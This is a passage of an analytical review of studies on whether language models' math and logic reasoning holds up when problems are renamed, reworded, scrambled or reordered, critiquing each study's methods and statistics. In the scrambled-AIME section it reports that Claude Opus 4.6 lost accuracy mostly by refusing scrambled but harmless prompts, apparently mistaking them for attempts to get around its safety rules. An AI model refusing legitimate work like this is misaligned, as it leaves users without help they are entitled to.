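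The rerun also provides good evidence of consistency. Each of the 100 families has 51 questions, the original and its 50 versions. Gemma 2 27B got every question right or every question wrong in 56 families. Its accuracy was about 88%, so it can have missed every question in at most 12 families and must have solved every question in at least 44. If its errors were scattered at random, the chance of solving a whole family would be 0.876⁵¹, or about 0.1%, and it would have almost no perfect families. Phi-2 had uniform results in only 16 families.

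### Larger numbers

One advantage of the originals is their smaller numbers. Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers written as digits in the two sets of questions and found a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic of 0.12. This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so at some cut-off, the share of numbers below it is 12 percentage points higher in the originals than in the new versions.

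Mirzadeh and colleagues had noticed that the new versions have more three-digit answers, but they considered the difference too small to matter. They checked the equations that Gemma 2 9B wrote in its solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% correct on GSM-Symbolic. But this difference grows over several steps. If a solution takes four equations, the chance of getting all of them right is 95.7% on GSM8K and 93.4% on GSM-Symbolic, a gap of more than two points.

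To measure the effect of number size, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. Mia's original problem, with 4, 6 and 5, scores 2.08, and the version with 7, 8 and 9 scores 2.70. They added this score to the equation for the eight models that had shown a significant drop. Larger numbers were associated with more errors for four of the eight. After they accounted for number size, the effect of new versions was no longer significant for four models (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma 2B, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 7B and an early Mistral model).

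The effects that were no longer significant did not necessarily disappear. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59, so number size plausibly accounts for much of the drop. For Gemma 2B, it rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, so the estimated effect barely changed even though it was no longer significant at the 5% level.

A more direct approach is to take the arithmetic away from the model. Długosz and colleagues asked the eight models to write a short Python program for each problem, which a computer then ran. In one of the two formats they tried, only Phi-3.5-mini still had a significant drop (*p* = 0.0495). In the other, no model did. With the first format, Phi-2 improved from 39.7% to 66.6% on the new versions, slightly above its 63% on the originals. It could evidently set up many problems whose arithmetic it had got wrong.

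But arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because rewording the solved examples in the prompt also made the drop insignificant for most of the eight models. Phi-3.5-mini's gap closed because the rewording cut its score on the originals from 87% to 73%, but its score on the new versions only from 79.4% to 72.8%. Długosz and colleagues tried the other prompts only on models that had shown a significant drop the first time. Some of those drops were probably large by luck and would have shrunk in any second test.

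A single wrong answer can also combine several failures. In one question, Valeria has 71 building blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 stacking rings for her nephew, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 238. The tube holds 90 balls. An early Mistral model made an arithmetic slip, adding the first three numbers to get 158 instead of 148. It then made a reasoning mistake by subtracting in the wrong order, taking 238 away from 158, and concluded that the question must contain an error.

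This re-evaluation covers only open models from 2024 or earlier with fewer than 30 billion parameters. The results weaken the Apple team's general claim about language models, but they don't show how larger or newer models behave.

### Questions the models had seen before

Contamination, meaning that test questions ended up in a model's training data, may also raise scores on the originals. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as a reason for the higher scores. It would explain why new names do little harm, since a remembered answer is still correct, and why new numbers do more. But harder arithmetic would also produce this pattern. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and the math-trained Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues favor the explanation that the models rely on learned patterns, because larger numbers didn't account for their drops and other prompts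 made the drops insignificant.

Singh and colleagues came across a more direct sign of recall. In a GSM8K problem, someone has 15 liters of peach drink that is four-sixths water, spills 6 liters of it, and adds the rest to 20 liters of grape drink that is two-fifths water. The mixture contains 14 liters of water. A faulty rewrite made the peach drink 60% water, which changed the answer to 13.4. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick still answered 14. It multiplied the remaining 9 liters of peach drink by two-thirds, a fraction that isn't in the rewrite, and marked its answer with the four hash signs used in GSM8K's solutions.

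*Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar gap on a larger scale. More than 30 models answered over 1,000 questions with randomized values and did better on kinds of questions they had seen before than on new kinds.

Singh and colleagues' results outside mathematics are weaker evidence of contamination than they look. They rewrote questions from three benchmarks and tested two models. Accuracy fell by about five points on the oldest benchmark, from 2022, and did not fall noticeably on the two newer ones, which would fit contamination. However, the only rewritten question they print from the 2022 benchmark has no correct option. It asks for the time span that covers a restaurant's happy hour and dinner, which together run from 2 pm to 10 pm, but the official answer is "2pm to 8pm".

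Contamination would mean that the scores on the originals are too high, but not that the models can't reason. If Gemma 2 9B's 87% comes partly from memory, its 79% on new versions is the better estimate of its ability. The Apple hypothesis is about remembered steps, which are harder to test with new versions because a model that has learned a sequence of steps and applies it correctly to new numbers would give the same answers as one with a stable procedure.

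### Newer models

Singh and colleagues at Oracle tested 14 newer model set-ups, including Grok 3, Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Each model answered each question at least five times. On average, accuracy was 2.4 points lower on GSM-Symbolic than on the 100 original questions. With medium reasoning effort, accuracy fell by 1.3 points for GPT-5 and 5.2 points for GPT-5.1. Plain paraphrases lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average.

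Without a correction for multiple tests, the drop on GSM-Symbolic was significant for seven of the 14 set-ups, and the drop on paraphrases was significant for none. After a Holm-Bonferroni correction of the published *p*-values, only Llama 4 Maverick's drop on GSM-Symbolic remains significant. Two or three faulty templates, like the one about the cod, could also produce a drop this small by themselves, because each template accounts for one point out of 100.

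The main purpose of *GSM-SEM* was to create versions that differ more from the originals. Singh and colleagues had language models either write a new question to fit an existing solution or move a question to a new setting while keeping its numbers. For example, a plague that infects people became a rumor that spreads. A program checked that the numbers matched, and human reviewers checked that each question made sense and still had the same answer.

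Changing the names and numbers in a problem doesn't guarantee that the new version has the same structure. In one version, Arjun has $1,100 and gets $11 in change. In another, Priya's change is 1% of her money, which requires an additional calculation. Other versions are easier than the original. One GSM8K question is about how much Watson earned in April, and it leaves the solver to supply the number of weeks in the month, but the rewrite states that there are four. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal check that the computation is the same.

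The size of the reported effect also depends on which rewritten questions are counted. Across all 685 rewrites of GSM8K questions, accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average. The researchers then removed some or all of the questions that three other models had all solved. At the strictest setting, 111 questions remained and the drop was 12 points. But selecting questions that at least one model had failed makes the set harder whatever the cause of the failures, and the original questions were not selected this way. The 2.3-point drop is therefore a better estimate of the effect of rewriting.

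Unlike the other studies, *GSM-Identity* (Negi, Puccetti and Esuli, 2026) compares models with people. It makes questions more complex while preserving their basic meaning. Models with about 7 billion parameters performed much like people on these modified questions, while models with more than 70 billion were more accurate than people and less affected by the modifications. This counts against the Apple team's assumption that someone who understands the math would hardly be affected by changes in how a problem is stated, although added complexity is a bigger change than a new name.

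### Flipped answers in three small models

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) report the highest rates of inconsistency. They paired 677 GSM8K problems with restated versions that have the same answer. In 341 pairs they replaced the names, and in 336 they changed only how the numbers were written, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". A pair counts as a flip if the model solves the original but gets the restatement wrong.

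| Model | All pairs | New names | New number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These rates are hard to reconcile with the other results. They are shares of all pairs, including those where the model got the original wrong, so Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals in the number-format group. In the Apple study, the versions of Mistral just before and just after this one solved 42% and 56% of the GSM8K originals. The samples and prompts differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but something other than reasoning may have contributed to the flips, such as answers in the wrong format. A flip rate also leaves out pairs that go from wrong to right. If there were few of those, new names alone would have lowered Mistral's accuracy by over 20 points, whereas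 the Apple team found that names had little effect on average accuracy.

Han and colleagues also looked inside the models for signs that an answer would flip. A language model processes text in a series of layers, 32 in Mistral and Llama and 28 in Qwen. A technique called the logit lens shows which word the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. The researchers used it to find the first layer at which the predictions for the original and restated problems differed. In Mistral this was layer 9.1 on average for flipped pairs and 11.6 for the rest, and the other two models showed a similar difference. The researchers also calculated how often the gap between the two predictions grew from one layer to the next after that point.

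Both measures differed significantly between flipped and other pairs in all three models, but neither predicted flips well. Predictions like these are usually scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen pair that didn't flip. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The highest AUC was 0.679, for the growth measure in Mistral. The highest was 0.593 for Llama and 0.605 for Qwen.

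In another experiment, Han and colleagues copied internal values from the model's run on the original problem into its run on the restatement, one layer at a time. This restored the correct answer in 43 of 60 flipped cases for Llama, 3 of 60 for Mistral and none for Qwen. They conclude that Llama's failures arise at particular places in the model, while the other models' failures are spread out. But the copied values come from a run that ended in the right answer and may already contain that answer, so restoring it doesn't prove that the copied layer caused the error. The researchers also tried to repair the models more permanently, and their best method fixed 12.2% of the flips in Llama and a smaller share in the other two.

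## Renaming symbols and rewording harder mathematics

The names in school word problems belong to people and objects. Harder mathematics also uses letters to name quantities. A proof is equally valid whether its author calls a radius *r*, *x* or *monument*, so a solver who keeps track of what each symbol stands for should succeed with any of them.

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) tested this in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* with a benchmark called PutnamGAP. They made five new versions of each of 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam Competition, a very hard annual contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Four versions rename the symbols, and the fifth changes the problem but keeps the plan of the proof.

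### One problem with four sets of names

A 1938 problem concerns a buoy made of a cylinder and two equal cones, each as tall as the cylinder. The task is to find the shape with the greatest volume for a given surface area. With radius *r* and cylinder height *h*, the volume is *V* = (5/3)π*r*²*h*, and it is greatest when *h*/*r* = 2√5/5, or about 0.89.

| Kind of name | Radius | Height | Volume |
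|---|---|---|---|
| Original | r | h | V |
| Helpful | radius | altitude | volume |
| Unrelated | monument | daybreak | calendar |
| Misleading | perimeterlength | depthvalue | surfacearea |
| Gibberish | qzxwvtnp | yrklsfhd | mnbvcxza |

Hao and colleagues use this problem as their illustration, but it can't show whether names matter. The question is entirely in words and reads the same in all four renamed versions. The new names appear only in the reference solution, which the model being tested never sees. Any difference in its results between these versions must come from chance or from the grader, another language model that compares each answer with the renamed reference. Any other problems of this type in the benchmark would reduce the measured average effect of new names.

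### Helpful, misleading and meaningless names

Each of 18 models answered every version once. The table shows the percentage correct for six of them and the average for all 18. Only the "Same plan" version changes the problem itself.

| Model | Original | Helpful | Unrelated | Misleading | Gibberish | Same plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
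| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 56.6 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| o3 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| o4-mini | 41.5 | 43.0 | 38.3 | 38.5 | 40.4 | 29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 22.2 | 21.7 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Average of 18 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 25.6 | 25.4 | 25.1 | 18.3 |

With 1,051 problems, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points either way. Two scores for the same model have to differ by roughly 4 points to be distinguishable from chance, or somewhat less because the problems are matched. Many of the individual drops under renaming are smaller than that. But 67 of the 72 renamed scores are below the original. These results aren't independent, because the models share the same questions, but a small real loss is still the most likely explanation.

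Misleading names lowered scores by 2.9 points on average, barely more than unrelated words (2.7) and slightly less than gibberish (3.2). If models relied on the meanings of names, calling a volume *surfacearea* should lower scores the most, but unrelated names such as *calendar* lowered them about as much. Helpful names lowered scores by only 0.8 points.

Hao and colleagues also report how often a model missed a renamed problem after solving the original. Pooled over all models, this happened for 30% of the solved problems with helpful names, 34% with unrelated names, and 36% with misleading names or gibberish. Helpful names barely lowered overall accuracy, because for every 100 problems, about 8.5 went from right to wrong and 7.7 went from wrong to right. Random variation between runs would produce much the same pattern. The study has no resampling baseline for renaming, so the best available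 comparison is with helpful names. The rates for the other kinds of names are about 4 to 6 percentage points higher.

Smaller models can lose much more. In a further check on 159 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, GPT-4.1 nano lost 21.4 points when gibberish replaced the symbols.

### Keeping the plan but changing the problem

In the fifth version of the buoy problem, a single cone half as tall as the cylinder replaces the two cones, and the flat bottom now counts toward the surface. The solver can still follow the same plan of writing the area and volume in terms of *r* and *h*, eliminating one variable, differentiating, checking the endpoints and finding the best ratio. But the algebra is harder, because the solver now has to clear an awkward square root and solve 15*k*³ − 32*k*² + 96*k* − 128 = 0, which gives a ratio of about 1.552.

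OpenAI's o3 wrote these versions, and five separate runs of o3, acting as judges, all had to approve each one twice in a row. Hao and colleagues calculate that a flawed version had less than a one in 10 billion chance of getting through. They assume that the judges make independent mistakes, which is implausible for five runs of the same model, and they estimate each judge's error rate from a check of only 25 decisions.

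Another 1938 problem shows how much a version can differ from the original. Contestants could either prove a fact about 4 × 4 determinants or answer a question about quadratic polynomials. o3 chose the polynomials and succeeded. The new version offers no choice and requires a 5 × 5 form of the determinant result and several further conclusions. o3 failed on this version, but not by failing to reuse a plan, since it had never attempted the determinant proof in the original.

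To check whether harder problems explained the drop, Hao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash compare the difficulty of each original with that of its fifth version. It judged the new version equally difficult in 537 pairs, harder in 487 and easier in 27. On the 537 equal pairs, average accuracy fell by 3.4 points (95% interval 2.1 to 4.8), from 21.5% to 18.1%, compared with 10 points on the full set. The originals in those pairs were harder, which left less room for accuracy to fall, but the relative loss was also smaller, at 16% compared with 35%. On the same problems, the worst kind of renaming lowered accuracy by 2.0 points.

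Hao and colleagues conclude that the main remaining weakness of strong models is in carrying a proof plan into a new setting. But their own difficulty check suggests that much of the large drop comes from harder problems. The remaining loss is modest, and its estimate depends on one model's judgment of which problems are equally hard.

### Scrambled contest problems

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered the text far more drastically. They applied 14 changes to the 2024 AIME, an American high-school contest whose answers are whole numbers. They tested five open models and three proprietary ones, with 8 or 16 attempts per problem in most conditions.

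None of the 14 is a plain renaming, and a reader would notice all of them. The mildest leave the text readable. One inserts pairs of canceling negations, as in "the not not least not not prime number". Another replaces words with their opposites and defines the replacements in the prompt. A third wraps words in labels, so that "number" becomes "2(number)", and a fourth reverses the order of the sentences but leaves each sentence intact.

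Other changes scramble the text by spelling every word backward, alternating the letters of two different problems, or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explains how to undo the change, but the model has to do that accurately before it can start on the mathematics.

All eight models did fairly well with the word substitutions. The scrambled text caused most of the drop in accuracy, and two open models, Qwen3-30B and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, scored zero when the letters of two problems alternated. On average across the changes, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-5.4, 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 47% for Qwen3-30B and 55% for Nvidia's Nemotron-7B.

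Golikov and colleagues interpret the large drops as evidence that the open models' reasoning depends on standard formatting. But they did not score the decoding separately, and one of their comparisons suggests that decoding is the main difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 98% of the problems when the text snaked along the rows of a grid and 65% when it snaked down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the 33-point gap must come from recovering the text.

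Two other features of the test lower the scores. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 41.7% on average, mostly because it refused to process prompts with scrambled characters, perhaps taking them for attempts to get around its safety rules. Golikov and colleagues cut off each answer at 32,000 tokens, the word pieces in which models read and write. On text arranged around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved no problems, so it probably hit the limit on many attempts.

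### Rewording by an instructor

Teachers often reword a problem so that students can't copy one another's answers. Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) imitated this in *MathRobust-LV*. They had Claude and Gemini write four new versions of each of 130 high-school competition problems. Each version changed the setting, wording and variable but kept the same numbers and answer. They then checked the 520 versions by hand and tested 34 models.

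Accuracy fell for 28 of the 34 models, and the average loss across all 34 was 2.5 points. Nvidia's OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B lost the most, 11.5 points, falling from 75.4% to 63.8%. GPT-5 went from 97.7% to 96.9%, a difference equivalent to one of the 130 original problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did no worse on the new versions. With only 130 original problems, a score of 83% has a standard error of 3.3 points, so most of the individual losses could be due to chance.

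Flaws in the rewording may also cause some of the losses. In Kirtane and colleagues' main example, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali took on 4*x* more dogs or if *x* of Nate's dogs moved to Denali. So (16 + 4*x*)/12 = (16 + *x*)/(12 − *x*), and *x* = 5.

In the new version, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. The two options are that Alice acquires 4*y* more first editions or that Bob gives her *y* signed copies. A signed copy doesn't become a first edition when Bob gives it to Alice, so the second option, read literally, leaves her with 16 first editions. The equation is then (16 + 4*y*)/12 = 16/(12 − *y*), which gives *y* = 8, but the official answer is still 5.

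This flaw may have shaped the benchmark. Kirtane and colleagues chose full rewrites partly because of a pilot on one problem, with five attempts per version. GPT-4o and o1-mini always solved the problem when only the variable or only the setting changed. On the two full rewrites, o1-mini never gave the expected answer, and GPT-4o gave it once in ten attempts. The paper prints all versions of the dog-walking problem, and the other full rewrite has the same flaw, since Bob gives Alice some of his crop although the two grow different crops. If this was the pilot problem, the models may have been answering the question as written.

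### Stories and equations

Nath and colleagues, who compared story problems, equations and equations in words, report that accuracy varied with the form of the problem even at temperature zero. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Llama 3.3 70B. For each model, the researchers measured the gap in accuracy between its best and worst forms.

That gap is bound to be positive even if the form makes no difference. A model that solves 80% of 85 problems has a standard error of 4.3 points, so three equally easy forms would differ by about 7 points from best to worst if the errors were independent. The significance tests compared direct answers with Python code within each form. The differences were reliable for stories and equations but not for equations in words, and all the effects were small (at most 0.073 on a scale where 1 is a perfect association). No test compared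 a story with its equation, so the study provides only weak evidence that the form itself matters.

### Recall, cues or reading load

Apart from chance and errors in the restated problems, a drop in accuracy could have at least three causes. A model might remember published solutions but fail to recognize the problems in new wording. New symbol names might suggest the wrong quantities. Or unfamiliar text might be harder to read and keep track of. Each cause would produce a different pattern of results.

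| Explanation | When the loss should be larger |
|---|---|
| Recall | On published problems than on new ones of equal difficulty |
| Misleading cues | With misleading names than with unrelated names of the same length |
| Reading load | With long or unfamiliar names than with short, familiar ones, on new problems too |

PutnamGAP has some evidence on recall. Hao and colleagues compared 518 problems that also appear in *Putnam-AXIOM*, an earlier benchmark by Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025), with the other 533. Renaming lowered scores by 2.7 points on the shared problems and 1.8 on the rest, while the versions with the same plan lowered them by 12.1 and 7.7. Both losses are larger on the shared problems by nearly the same factor, about 1.6. If models were remembering answers, the loss on those problems should be disproportionately large when the answer changes. The larger losses could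 still be a sign of recall, but a simpler possibility is that the shared problems are easier, which leaves more room for scores to fall. The other 533 may not be new to the models either, since a third dataset, PutnamBench, contains the English text of 640 Putnam problems.

Comparing the two halves of MathRobust-LV also gives little support to the idea that models recall problems they have seen before. Half the problems come from MATH, a benchmark that has been public since 2021 and that many developers use, and the rest come from a website of past contests. Rewording lowered scores by about 1.5 points on the MATH half and 3.5 points on the other half. But more than half of the website problems involve counting and probability, compared with 9% of the MATH problems, and a small change in wording can easily change the answer to such problems.

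Misleading cues can't explain much of the PutnamGAP result, because the misleading names added little harm. Length alone can't explain it either, because helpful names like *altitude* did much less harm than equally long names like *daybreak*. None of the three worse kinds of name indicates what each symbol stands for, so a model has to keep track of this itself, much as people in the monster puzzles had to keep imagined sizes in mind.

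If that is the cause, translating the names back should help. In a small trial with 100 gibberish versions, o3 improved from 48% to 58% when Hao and colleagues suggested in the prompt that it restore clear symbols (*p* = 0.077), but only to 53% when they also required it to summarize the changes. They did not try the same prompts on the original problems, so the hint may have helped for some other reason.

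A better experiment would use both published problems and newly written ones of similar difficulty, all with symbols in the question. Each problem would appear in separate versions with its original letters, different single letters, helpful names, unrelated names and misleading names, and the three kinds of names would have the same number of tokens. The model would answer every version several times, and a program would restore the original symbols before grading so that strange names couldn't affect the grader. The experiment would also have to be large. If 15% of matched pairs have one right and one wrong answer, the measured drop in accuracy on 500 problems has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, which is more than half the size of the effect in PutnamGAP.

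### Newer models

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2026, is the newest model that Hao and colleagues tested on renamed symbols. They sampled 100 problems, of which 76 to 87 produced usable pairs. The model's score fell by 3.5 points with helpful names, 4.7 with unrelated ones, 8.1 with misleading ones and 11.8 with gibberish. On the versions with the same plan, it fell from 56.6% to 32.9%. Only the drop on the same-plan versions remains significant after correcting for five tests. The losses from renaming are larger than the averages for the older models, but the sample is too small to show that the newer model is more sensitive.

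The strongest models of late 2026 are much better at mathematics than any of these and have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. They are unlikely to fail often on contest problems with odd variable names. But there appear to be no published tests of renamed symbols on GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or their closest rivals. Such a test would be easier to interpret than PutnamGAP in one respect. If a model almost always solves the original problems, its results vary less by chance, so any effect of renaming is easier to detect.

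## Reordering the premises

Reordering changes the sequence of a problem's statements but, unlike renaming, keeps their wording. If A implies B, B implies C, and A is true, then C follows whatever order the statements come in, so a solver with a stable procedure should always reach the same conclusion. However, some orders may make the solver search longer for the statement it needs next, which leaves more room for mistakes.

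### Rules in and out of proof order

*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on logic problems made up of facts and rules. The rules use nonsense words, as in "If fum, then wozz", and have up to three conditions. The facts describe a person called Alice. The model has to prove one more thing about her and name the fact or rule behind each step.

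The conclusion is always provable, so a model could get every answer right by saying "true". Chen and colleagues therefore marked a response correct only if the whole proof was valid, and a single invented fact or rule counted as an error.

They graded each ordering of the rules with Kendall's tau (τ), a measure of how closely two rankings agree. Take three rules:

1. If A, then B.
2. If B, then C.
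3. If C, then D.

Given that A is true, a proof of D uses the rules in the order 1, 2, 3. Three rules form three pairs, and the prompt lists each pair either in proof order or in reverse:

τ = (pairs in proof order − reversed pairs) / all pairs

| Order in the prompt | Pairs in proof order | Reversed pairs | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 2 | −1/3 |
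| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 |

The proofs used 4 to 12 rules, with 200 problems for each length. Every problem appeared at five values of τ, and in versions with 5 or 10 distracting rules not used in the proof. The table shows the percentage of valid proofs for the 12-rule problems without distracting rules.

| Model | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
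| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A score near 80% on 200 problems has a standard error of about 3 points, so GPT-4-turbo's drop of at least 12 points when the premises are not in proof order is too large to be chance. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model.

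Order mattered little in short proofs. With four to six rules, GPT-4-turbo scored at least 98% whether the rules were in proof order, reversed or shuffled. Errors accumulating over more steps explain only part of the lower accuracy on longer proofs. On shuffled lists of 12 rules, the model averaged 80.8%, which implies an error rate of about 1.8% per step. The same rate over four steps would give 93%, but the model scored 98.8%. It therefore made more errors per step in the longer problems, as one would expect if the difficulty lies in finding the right rule among many.

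The tests with distracting rules support the same conclusion. Adding ten of these rules lowered GPT-4-turbo's score on 12-rule problems from 96.5% to 57.5% in proof order and from 80.8% to 40.0% in shuffled order. The gap between the two orders grew only slightly in percentage points, from 15.7 to 17.5, but it rose from 16% to 30% of the proof-order score. Changing where the useful rules appeared among the distracting ones barely affected PaLM 2-L's score, so the cause isn't that the model overlooks the middle of a long text.

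### Inventing a missing fact

Most of the invalid proofs by GPT-4-turbo and PaLM 2-L contained an invented fact. For GPT-4-turbo, the share of responses with this error rose from 1.5% in proof order to between 10% and 12.5% in the other orders. For PaLM 2-L, it rose from 8.5% in proof order to 30% in reverse order.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to use rules in the order listed. Suppose the prompt lists the three rules above in the order 2, 1, 3. A model that starts with rule 2 needs B, which it has not derived yet. It writes that B is true without first applying rule 1, then goes on to C. It still reaches the correct conclusion, but the proof is invalid.

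Scoring only the conclusions would have hidden most of this effect. PaLM 2-L wrongly said the conclusion was unprovable in no more than 2% of cases, whatever the order. If its other faulty proofs reached the right conclusion, at least 98% of its answers were correct in every order, even though its share of valid proofs fell from 88% to 57.5%.

One sound way to solve these problems is to go down the list, apply every rule whose conditions are known, and repeat from the top until the conclusion appears. If the rules are in proof order, one pass is enough. With three rules, the orders 2, 1, 3 and 2, 3, 1 take two passes, and 3, 2, 1 takes three. For a simple chain of 12 rules, a random order takes six or seven passes on average, and the reverse order takes 12. A solver that makes only one pass and invents any missing facts would still get a perfect score on problems in proof order, so a high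 score on those problems is no evidence that a model can search.

A model that invents a fact is no longer following a stable procedure. Merely needing more work to find the next rule, as people do with the harder version of the monster puzzle, would still be compatible with one. However, the evidence for the one-pass explanation is indirect, because the error counts don't show how often the invented fact was the one the next listed rule required.

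The two stronger models also reacted differently to reverse order. PaLM 2-L did worst on it, as a solver that works forward from the facts would. GPT-4-turbo did better on reverse order than on shuffled lists when the problems included distracting rules. With five distracting rules, it proved 72.5% of the 12-rule problems in reverse order and 57.2% on shuffled lists. Reverse order suits a solver that works back from the conclusion (D needs C, C needs B, B needs A), because the rules appear in the order it needs them. The two models may therefore have been searching in different directions.

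Chen and colleagues suggest that language models' preference for proof order may come from generating text left to right, from habits learned from training data, or both. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that models can still extract answers from written reasoning after researchers shuffle its lines, so left-to-right generation can't be an absolute barrier. The possible role of training data is a reason to train models on reordered versions of the same problem, as in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025).

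### Reordering the sentences of a story

Chen and colleagues also made a benchmark called R-GSM by reordering the sentences in 220 GSM8K problems, leaving the last sentence in place. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0% for GPT-4-turbo, from 86.4% to 79.5% for PaLM 2-L, from 80.5% to 69.1% for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and from 67.3% to 51.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

In one reordered problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills. After getting home, he spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. The problem states only afterward that he lost 10 bills on the way home. Because the loss came first, he had 40 bills when he got home, spent 20 of them, tripled the remaining $400 to $1,200, and ended up with 240 five-dollar bills. All four models failed this version after solving the original. The printed wrong answer, 290, comes from subtracting the 10 lost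 bills at the end.

Unlike a list of logical rules, a story has a natural order. Readers normally assume that events happened in the order the text describes them, and only the phrase about getting home indicates otherwise here. Reordering a story can therefore make it harder to understand, as well as harder to search. Mistakes about the order of events accounted for 45% of the problems that GPT-4-turbo got wrong only after reordering.

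The drop on R-GSM is probably larger than it would be for a typical reordering because of how the benchmark was built. For each problem, a program tried different orders until one made a model fail. If that order kept the correct answer, the researchers could use it for their rewrite. The paper doesn't name the model or give the number of problems whose new order came from this search.

Searching for an order that a model gets wrong can find failures even when order has no effect. A five-sentence problem with a fixed last sentence has 23 alternative orders. If a model has a 95% chance of being right on each one, and its errors are independent, it will get at least one wrong for 69% of such problems (1 − 0.95²³). The models ran at temperature zero, so a failure found in the search would tend to recur in the test.

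The percentages imply that GPT-4-turbo went from right to wrong on about 21 problems and from wrong to right on only one. This kind of selection would produce a result this lopsided, but so could a real effect of order. If the search used only one of the four models, the other three models' drops in accuracy are better evidence of a real effect, though they still come from orders chosen for being difficult.

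The logic problems don't have this flaw, because Chen and colleagues chose their orderings by τ. But the effect depends on the task even with unselected orderings. Jiang and Zhai used lists of people in a line, and reshuffling alone changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points.

### Reasoning models and logic puzzles

A reasoning model can write out a long search, which should help if the difficulty is going back and forth through a list. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open reasoning models of 15 to 120 billion parameters. The puzzles consist of either-or statements, such as "Either door 1 is closed or door 2 is open (or both)", which means that if door 1 is open, door 2 is open too. The model has to decide whether all the statements can be true together and, if they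 can, give a combination of open and closed doors that makes them true.

The researchers used a program to generate four types of puzzle, then compared the program's original order of statements with a random order. Order made a statistically significant difference for all four types, which means that long written reasoning had not removed the effect. They show the size of the effect only in a chart.

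However, shuffling improved results on one type of problem, in which pairs of statements force two doors to be always alike or always opposite. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that grouping related statements together had misled the models into settling on a wrong structure too early.

In another test, they moved a single statement that linked two otherwise separate groups. Its position had no significant effect, which they attribute to the models' habit of restating the puzzle as an unordered set before trying to simplify it. That habit would make sense as part of a consistent method, but it evidently didn't protect the models when the whole list was reordered. The test used only ten puzzles per setting, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

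Limits on answer length may also have contributed to the differences. The researchers counted unfinished answers as wrong, and in their main experiment 30.5% of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's answers ran over the limit, compared with none of GPT-OSS-120B's. If a shuffled list takes longer to work through, some models will lose points on it because they reach the limit before finishing.

### Reordering words within a sentence

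*Lost in Reordering* (Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of word order within sentences rather than the order of premises. The study used Hindi and Malayalam translations of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, and rearranged groups of words inside each sentence while keeping the sentences in their original order. Both languages have much freer word order than English. In Hindi, for example, the usual order is "the child in the field is playing", but "is playing the child in the field" is also acceptable.

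All six open models did worse on the rearranged questions. When asked in Hindi to reason step by step without a solved example, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 84.0% to 73.6%, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 56.6% to 25.4%. Llama's drop depended heavily on the prompt, shrinking to 8.2 points (from 38.7% to 30.6%) when the prompt included one solved example. Answers were limited to 512 tokens, which may have cut off some correct solutions.

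Some of the rearranged questions may have been hard to read. Nhayakkat and colleagues used language-processing software to measure how closely their meaning matched the originals. In Hindi, the rearranged questions scored 6 to 11 points higher than versions with their words in fully random order. In Malayalam, the difference was less than one point on three of the four measures, so these scores are weak evidence that the Malayalam questions kept their meaning.

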